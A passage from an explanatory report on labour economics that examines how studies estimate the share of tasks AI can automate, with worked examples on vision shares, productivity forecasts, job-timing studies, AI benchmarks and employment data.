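rate for the whole economy = Σ (δ × r × pay for the task) ÷ total pay

The numerator includes only tasks for which a firm adopts AI. The rate among automatable work also has δ in its denominator, so an error in δ that affects all tasks equally largely cancels out there, but not in the rate for the whole economy.

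Take an invented economy with $1 billion in total pay and two vision tasks, A and B, which each account for $20 million. AI does all of the visual part of task A (r = 1), at a cost of $5 million. A system for task B would cost too much. The analyst puts δ at 0.8 for both tasks, but the true values may be lower:

| True values | Automatable pay | Pay saved | Rate among automatable work | Rate for the economy |
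|---|---|---|---|---|
| δ = 0.8 for both, as estimated | $32 million | $16 million | 50% | 1.6% |
| δ = 0.4 for both | $16 million | $8 million | 50% | 0.8% |
| δ = 0.4 for both, and the system for A costs $10 million | $16 million | 0 | 0% | 0% |
| δ = 0.4 for A only | $24 million | $8 million | 33% | 0.8% |
| δ = 0.4 for B only | $24 million | $16 million | 67% | 1.6% |

Halving both vision shares leaves the first rate at 50% and halves the second. But if the system for A costs $10 million, the smaller saving no longer covers it, so the firm doesn't adopt AI and both rates fall to zero. Errors that affect only one of the tasks can raise or lower the rate among automatable work.

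Adoption decisions should matter most when each firm builds its own system, because the savings from automating many tasks are then close to the costs. When one system serves the whole economy, the savings on most tasks far exceed the costs. If the true vision shares were all half the estimates, the 99.6% would probably change little, but the upper limit of 4% of all pay would fall to about 2%.

Errors that differ randomly between tasks distort the totals less. If each estimate of δ is typically off by 20 percentage points and all tasks have equal weight, the average over the screeners' eight tasks is off by about 7 points, and the average over 420 tasks by about 1 point. But as with raters, adding more tasks doesn't reduce an error that all the estimates share.

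Neither study tests how its results depend on δ. Svanberg and colleagues vary engineering costs, data costs, computing prices, accuracy and several other inputs. They have no separate vision share to vary because they count each task–activity pair as entirely visual.

Svanberg and colleagues came closest to such a test when they calculated what happens if AI produces more or less value than the worker it replaces. Doubling the value raised the share worth automating from 23% to 30%. For a firm deciding whether to adopt AI, halving δ has the same effect as halving this value. They found that value must change exponentially to change automation linearly, so halving it might reduce the 23% to about 16%. Halving δ would also reduce the visual part of the pay from 1.6% to 0.8% of the total. Together, these changes would reduce the pay worth automating from about 0.4% of the total to 0.13%.

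### Is δ in the published results?

It is also unclear whether Li and colleagues' results include the vision share, δ. The theoretical part of their paper includes δ in the benefit of automation, both rates, and the cost of labelling images. But the step-by-step account in appendix I.3 has no separate term for it in the benefit or the final automation rate.

The text does not make clear where δ enters. Li and colleagues describe the task's weight as the time spent on "this visual task", so they may have already multiplied it by δ, but their formula for the weight contains only the importance rating and an adjustment for activities.

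If δ is missing, the published rates are calculated as if all 420 tasks were entirely visual. With an average vision share of 70%, for example, the screeners' rate would fall from 24% to about 17%, and the upper limit for the whole economy would fall from 4% to 2.8%. Publishing the code or the individual vision shares would show whether δ is missing.

### How the 23% entered a forecast for the whole economy

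The best-known use of the 23% is in a forecast that isn't mainly about computer vision. Acemoglu (2025), in *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI*, estimated how much AI will raise productivity over ten years. The method relies on a result called Hulten's theorem, which in this case means that

productivity gain = share of GDP from tasks that AI affects × average cost saving in those tasks

*Contra Acemoglu on AI*, a reply posted on the forum LessWrong, traces the sources of Acemoglu's inputs. Eloundou and colleagues estimate that about 20% of tasks are exposed to AI. Multiplying this by the 23% from Svanberg and colleagues gives 4.6% of GDP. The cost saving, which averages around 30%, comes from experiments in which workers used AI.

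Multiplying 4.6% by 30% would give a gain of about 1.4%. Acemoglu's productivity estimate is lower, partly because labour is only one of the costs of production. MIT's *What do we know about the economics of AI?* gives his estimate as roughly 0.05% a year, with GDP rising by 1.1% to 1.6% over the decade.

The LessWrong post calls this part of the analysis "somewhat suspect" and also objects that Acemoglu leaves out other ways in which AI could affect the economy. There are good reasons to be wary of the 23% in particular. It describes vision systems that each firm pays to develop for itself, but the 20% refers to tasks exposed to language models, which many firms use as a shared service. Replacing the 23% with other results from the two vision studies changes the product enormously:

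| Share worth automating | Assumption | Share of GDP affected |
|---|---|---|
| 10.8% | Li and colleagues, one system per firm | 2.2% |
| 23% | Svanberg and colleagues, one system per firm | 4.6% |
| 88% | Svanberg and colleagues, one system for the economy | 17.6% |
| 99.6% | Li and colleagues, one system for the economy | 19.9% |

If the cost saving stays the same, the productivity gain changes in proportion, so the highest estimate is about nine times the lowest. None of these percentages was estimated for language models. Svanberg and colleagues expected their approach to apply to language too, but noted that language systems transfer more easily between settings and that firms often already have the text needed to train them. Both differences suggest that 23% is too low for language models. Svanberg and colleagues left it to future work to measure how many language tasks need no customisation.

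Svanberg and colleagues calculated the 23% for costs at the time of their study, but MIT describes it as the share of automatable vision tasks that firms could profitably automate within the next ten years. In the study's simulations, the share passes 50% in 2026 if system costs fall by half every year, but stays below 50% until at least 2042 if costs fall by 10% a year.

The 23% and the 30% also measure different kinds of automation. Svanberg and colleagues asked whether a firm would save money by replacing a worker on a task, while people in the experiments did the work with AI's help. AI that assists a worker can be worth paying for even when AI that replaces one isn't, so the 23% may exclude tasks where firms could still get the 30% saving.

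The 30% in this calculation corresponds to δ × r, the share of a task's cost that AI saves. That figure may be too high for the economy as a whole. *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026) notes that most evidence on savings comes from tasks that are relatively easy for AI, and that tasks which depend more on context will be harder to automate. Acemoglu allows for this by assuming that firms automate the easy tasks first.

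*Does the AI Productivity Dividend Diminish?* (2026) considers such forecasts informative but points out that researchers have rarely estimated some of the inputs directly, particularly how gains vary across tasks and firms. To replace the 23% with a direct estimate, researchers would have to calculate the cost of a language system for each exposed task and compare it with the wages paid for that task, as the two vision studies did for cameras.

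## Comparing estimated shares with observed work

Most estimates of automatable shares come from people or language models reading descriptions of work. Researchers can check these estimates against real work in four ways, each testing a different part of the estimate.

| Check | What it measures | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Timing people at work | How long each part of a job takes | Whether AI could do that part |
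| Testing AI on the work | How often the result is good enough | How much of the job the test covers |
| Recording the use of AI | Which tasks people already bring to AI | What AI could do but nobody has tried |
| Following jobs and pay | What happened to workers | Why it happened |

### Timing radiologists and truck drivers

In autumn 2012, a trained observer followed 14 radiologists through their working days at three hospitals in and around Vancouver. *The Evolving Role of the Radiologist* (Dhanoa, Dhesi and colleagues, 2013) reports that the radiologists spent 36.4% of their time reading images. They spent more time on other work, such as supervising scans, carrying out image-guided procedures and advising other doctors. According to *Radiologists spend only a third of their time reading images* (Yee, 2013), the study left out interventional radiologists, and including them would have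 lowered the share further.

The share was higher in *Workflow Interruptions and Effect on Study Interpretation Efficiency* (2022), where 13 paediatric radiologists spent 52% of 61 observed hours reading images. Interruptions took up nearly all the rest and also slowed reading, by one minute for an X-ray and ten minutes for an MRI scan. The radiologists would presumably read faster if someone else answered the phone, much as supermarket cashiers scanned faster when they no longer had to collect payment.

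*The Effect of AI on the Radiologist Workforce* (Langlotz, 2025) averages the Vancouver results with those of a study of a neuroradiology trainee to get 66.7%. This figure is higher partly because it includes performing procedures as well as reading images. An AI system that could do all of the reading could therefore take over at most 36%, 52% or 67% of the job, depending on whom the researchers observed and what they counted. The vision share is probably lower still, because all three figures include dictating reports as well as looking at images.

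For truck drivers, we can compare working time with the importance ratings that both vision studies used as weights. O*NET's *Heavy and Tractor-Trailer Truck Drivers* lists 29 tasks, three of which are driving: transporting goods, going to weigh stations and manoeuvring into loading positions. These three account for about 11% of the total importance. But in a University of Michigan survey cited in *Safe rates and unpaid labor* (2020), drivers worked an average of 11.4 hours a day and drove for 8.4 of them, or about 73% of their time. This is nearly seven times driving's share of the total importance.

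As a result, every other task gets too much weight. Inspecting loads, vehicles and empty trailers also accounts for about 11% of the total importance, but these three tasks take only about 3% of the working day if drivers' non-driving time divides in proportion to importance. The true figure may be lower, since non-driving time includes waiting to load and unload, which isn't on O*NET's list. The survey is more than 20 years old, but only a very large change in the job would close a gap of this size.

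Both vision studies value saved time at the worker's wage, but according to the survey, US truck drivers usually get no pay for non-driving duties. A camera that shortens the inspection by ten minutes may therefore save the firm nothing in wages, although the driver could set off earlier.

Gittleman and Monaco (2020) argue in *Truck-Driving Jobs* that predictions of millions of lost trucking jobs are overstated, partly because drivers do more than drive. Their short summary of the work, *Automation Isn't About to Make Truckers Obsolete* (2019), lists securing cargo, keeping logs and dealing with customers among the other tasks. They also note that sensors can detect a low tyre or an unbalanced load, but a person still has to fix the problem.

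Gittleman and Monaco also note that a task can be automatable for some drivers and not for others. They assumed "level 4" automation, in which the system does all the driving but only under certain conditions. Developers were mostly aiming at long motorway journeys, and only about a quarter of heavy trucks made trips of more than 200 miles. They therefore estimated that about 450,000 jobs could be lost. An analyst who gives the O*NET task of driving a heavy truck a single automatable share would miss this difference between drivers.

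### Testing AI on written exercises

Mertens and colleagues tested 41 language models, released between June 2023 and August 2025, on the short exercises GPT-5 wrote for O*NET tasks above the study's 10% time-saving threshold. GPT-5 also checked that each exercise included all the necessary information and covered a meaningful part of the task.

People with at least six months' experience in the occupation rated the answers from 1 to 9 and weren't told that AI had written them. A score of 7 or more meant that a manager would accept the answer without edits. The first wave of the survey ran from September 2025 to July 2026 and produced 60,845 ratings of answers to 12,078 exercises, covering 6,648 tasks. That is about five ratings per exercise, and each participant rated five answers to the same exercise, so nearly every exercise must have had only one judge. The results therefore can't show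 how often two experienced workers would agree.

Across all the models, 60% of answers were usable without edits, 49.7% were at least as good as an average worker's, and 27% were better. The success rate on the published curve falls only slightly with task length, from about 63% for exercises that take a person one hour to 57% for those that take ten hours.

On exercises that take a person about an hour and a half, the best models' success rate rose from 60% in the second quarter of 2024 to 70% in the third quarter of 2025. If this trend has continued, the rate should be about 78% by the end of 2026. Mertens and colleagues project success rates of 88% to 97% by 2030, depending on the length of the task, but they treat these figures as upper bounds because progress may slow.

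These success rates cover only work that ends in a written answer, so they are not automatable shares of whole jobs. They range from 49.8% for legal work to 69.0% for installation, maintenance and repair. The rate for cleaning and grounds maintenance is 66.8%, but a language model could not do two-thirds of a cleaner's job, because little of that job ends in a written answer. If such work takes up 10% of a cleaner's time, a success rate of 66.8% means that AI could fully take over about 7% of the job. The cleaner would also need time to find out which answers were unusable.

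The exercises make even the written part easier than it is at work, because each one comes with all the information needed. A manager writing a report may spend most of the time finding the figures. Mertens and colleagues acknowledge that their test leaves out work that involves opening files, using other software or talking to people over several exchanges.

### Testing AI on whole projects

The Remote Labor Index is a harder test. AI agents attempt freelance projects that clients paid for, and the score is the percentage of projects in which the result is at least as good as a human professional's. The best score was 2.5% when the index came out in October 2025. In November 2026, Anthropic reported in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* that Claude Fable 5.2 had scored 41.3%, compared with about 21% each for Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

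In autumn 2025, then, the best language models wrote usable answers to about 70% of the exercises, but the best agent completed only 2.5% of the projects. The projects were different work, but a score for whole projects is also bound to be lower than a score for their parts, because one bad part can spoil the result, just as one wrong check spoils a vehicle inspection. Suppose that every project has ten equally long parts, that all ten have to be good enough, and that failures are independent:

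chance of completing the project = (chance of getting one part right)¹⁰

An agent that gets 69% of the parts right would complete about 2.5% of projects, and one that gets 91.5% right would complete about 41%. Increasing the share of parts done correctly by one-third would raise the index more than sixteenfold.

Failures may cluster in certain projects. An agent that completes 41.3% of projects gets 41.3% of all parts right if it fails at every part of the other projects, but about 94% if it gets only one part wrong in each of them. The index is consistent with both figures, so we can't use it to work out the automatable share of a typical project.

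The index doesn't measure the time saved either. A video might fail because of one misspelt caption that a person could correct in a minute, while a building plan with one wrong measurement might have to be redrawn from the beginning. To convert the index into working time, researchers would need to have professionals finish the failed projects and record how long it takes.

### Turning recorded use into a fraction

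Massenkoff and McCrory (2026) developed a measure for Anthropic called observed exposure, which is based on records of what people ask Claude to do at work. The measure covers 17,998 O*NET tasks and uses conversations from August and November 2025. Steele and Cruz (2026) describe it in *Helping People Choose Careers in the Age of AI*, in a comparison of several exposure measures.

A task scores zero if it accounts for fewer than 100 queries, or 0.0025% of the traffic, which implies a sample of about four million. It also scores zero if the 2023 scores from Eloundou and colleagues suggest that a language model couldn't halve the time it takes, even with extra software. For all other tasks,

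observed exposure = 0.5 + 0.5 × automated share of use

The automated share here is the fraction of use in which people hand the work over to Claude instead of doing it with Claude's help. A task scores 0.5 if people always stay in control and 1 if they always hand it over.

In a hypothetical job with ten tasks of equal length, people use Claude for two. They stay in control throughout the first, which scores 0.5, and hand over 60% of the second, which scores 0.8. The other eight score 0, so the job's average is 1.3/10, or 0.13. Real occupations score between 0 and 0.73 and average 0.08.

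Steele and Cruz interpret a task's score as the fraction of the task that Claude was handling, which seems too generous. Assisted use has a fixed value of 0.5, regardless of how much of the work Claude does. If thousands of accountants each ask Claude one quick question during a two-day audit, the audit still scores at least 0.5. Observed exposure is useful for finding where people use AI, but its fractions are not shares of working time.

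A low score doesn't prove that a task has a small automatable share. There are many other possible explanations:

- The employer may not allow AI, or workers may not have tried it.
- Connecting the model to the necessary files may cost too much.
- People may use a different model. Steele and Cruz add data from OpenAI to their own measure because people use ChatGPT and Claude differently.
- The occupation may be too small to reach 100 queries, even if everyone in it uses Claude regularly.
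- The technology may not be a chatbot at all. A garage that checks tyres with a camera won't appear in Claude's records.

Another problem is that observed exposure is set to zero for about 44% of tasks based on the older scores, however often people use Claude for them. If Eloundou and colleagues wrongly rated a task as unsuitable for AI, its observed exposure is still zero even when the records contain thousands of queries for that task. An analyst who wants to check exposure scores against use should therefore start from the raw usage data.

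Recorded use also depends on whether researchers count firms or employees. Svanberg and colleagues cite a 2023 study which found that fewer than 6% of US firms used AI-related technologies, but these firms had 18% of all employees. Svanberg and colleagues' cost model would predict low adoption even for entirely visual tasks, because most firms are too small to pay for a custom vision system.

### Comparing exposure with unemployment

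If AI replaces workers, it should eventually affect employment. Svanberg and colleagues tested whether their measures could explain differences in unemployment risk between broad groups of US occupations from 2010 to 2020. This risk is the probability that a worker in a given occupation, state and month receives unemployment benefits. For each group, they measured how much of its work consists of vision tasks and how close those tasks are to being worth automating.

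Together, the two measures explained 10.9% of the variation. The older automation score from Arntz and colleagues explained 10.7%, Webb's three patent-based scores explained 8.9%, and Frey and Osborne's probabilities explained 0.1%. Svanberg and colleagues consider their result notable because it covers only computer vision, while most of the others cover many kinds of automation.

However, computer vision probably caused very little of this unemployment. Svanberg and colleagues write in the same paper that the vision tasks worth automating had only recently become so, which means few firms could have replaced workers with cameras during most of the 2010s. The measures may instead have picked up other differences between the groups. Builders, for example, lose work every winter, so a measure that happens to be higher for construction would help to explain unemployment even if no building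 firm used computer vision. Such coincidences are easy to find with only about 22 broad groups. The two measures together also lead the single measure from Arntz and colleagues by just 0.2 percentage points.

Frank and colleagues analysed monthly unemployment insurance records from January 2015 to October 2025. They found that unemployment risk in occupations exposed to language models began to rise in early 2022, months before ChatGPT was released that November, and levelled off after the release. They also analysed more than ten million LinkedIn profiles and found that graduates from 2021 onwards were less likely than earlier graduates to start in exposed jobs, with gaps that also opened before the release. This timing is evidence against the common view that ChatGPT's release is to blame for worse job prospects in these occupations.

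Interest rates seem to explain much of the change. The US central bank began raising them eight months before ChatGPT came out, and the difference in unemployment risk between exposed and other occupations followed them closely. Exposure appeared to have a large effect after the release when Frank and colleagues left interest rates out of their model, but the effect was no longer significant once they allowed exposed occupations to react differently to interest rates.

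Other researchers have found signs that AI does reduce employment. Steele and Cruz cite a 2025 study of payroll data by Brynjolfsson and colleagues, who found that employment fell by up to 13% among early- and mid-career workers in the most exposed occupations. But they also cite Lambert and Schindler (2026), who think that remote work better explains the fall in entry-level hiring. Jobs that people can do from home are often ones that language models can help with (the correlation is 0.7), so it is hard to separate the two effects.

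### Why employment can't reveal the automatable share

Even a perfect estimate of AI's effect on employment wouldn't show how much of a task AI can do. Consider a job that consists of a single task. If a is the fraction of the work done at firms that adopt the technology, and g is the growth in the amount of work, then

hours afterwards ÷ hours before = (1 − a × δ × r) × (1 + g)

In these invented cases, the substitution ratio r is always 0.5:

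| Automatable share (δ) | Adoption (a) | Growth in work (g) | Change in hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 80% | 50% | 25% | 0% |
| 80% | 25% | 0% | −10% |
| 20% | 100% | 0% | −10% |

An economist who sees no change in hours can't tell whether firms ignored the technology or used it to meet growing demand. A 10% fall in hours could come from a large automatable share with little adoption or a small one with complete adoption. Firms may also stop hiring before a system arrives, or take decades to reorganise afterwards, as AT&T did with its telephone operators.

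Radiology shows how much demand can matter. Langlotz projects that AI will reduce radiologists' hours by 33% within five years, with a range of 14% to 49%, but considers job losses unlikely because the number of scans keeps growing. The workload would have to grow by 49% to cancel out a 33% reduction. The number of cross-sectional scans, such as CT and MRI, nearly doubled over the past decade, or grew by about 41% every five years. At that rate, total hours would still fall by about 5%. But Langlotz also expects that many hospitals won't adopt all of the tools, which would make the reduction smaller. In ten years, employment figures for radiologists might look much the same whether AI could do 20% of their work or 60%.

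### Testing a vision share directly

The most direct test would be to time each step of a task before and after a firm installs a camera, and over the same period at similar workplaces without one. No published study seems to have done this for a vision share. Gong and Png used a similar method, timing the same cashiers with and without payment machines, but those machines don't use vision. Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues followed hospitals as they introduced a vision system, but measured overall speed and output instead of the time for each step.

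For the truck driver's 25-minute inspection and maintenance task, researchers could choose at random which of a company's depots get cameras first. The others would serve as the comparison group. The average times, in minutes, might look like this:

| Step | Camera depots: before | After | Other depots: before | After | Effect of the camera |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Look over the tyres, lights and bodywork | 9 | 3 | 9 | 8.5 | −5.5 |
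| Check the camera's results | 0 | 1.5 | 0 | 0 | +1.5 |
| Everything else | 16 | 16.5 | 16 | 15.5 | +1 |
| **Total** | **25** | **21** | **25** | **24** | **−3** |

Depots with the camera became four minutes faster, but those without it also became one minute faster, perhaps because drivers hurry when someone is timing them. The camera therefore saved three minutes, or about 12% of the task. The step timings show that drivers spent 5.5 minutes less on looking, but the overall saving was smaller because they lost 2.5 of those minutes to checking the results and to slower work elsewhere.

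This would test the time saved, but δ could still be higher, because drivers may have kept looking at tyres that the camera had already judged correctly. To test δ itself, the researchers would need a third group of depots where drivers rely on the camera and skip the nine minutes of looking. Mechanics would then inspect the vans again without knowing which group each one belongs to. If they find no more missed faults than at the other depots, the camera can take over those nine minutes, and the low estimate of 36% holds. If they find many more cracked lamps but no more worn tyres, only the time spent on lamps has to move to the non-automatable share.

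Such a study needn't be very large. If inspection times typically vary by eight minutes, timing about 250 inspections in each of the four cells of the two-group comparison would measure the three-minute saving to within about two minutes. This would take roughly 400 hours of observation, or more if drivers at the same depot tend to work at the same speed. The third group would need more vans, because serious faults are rare and the mechanics would have to inspect many sound vehicles to find a few missed faults.
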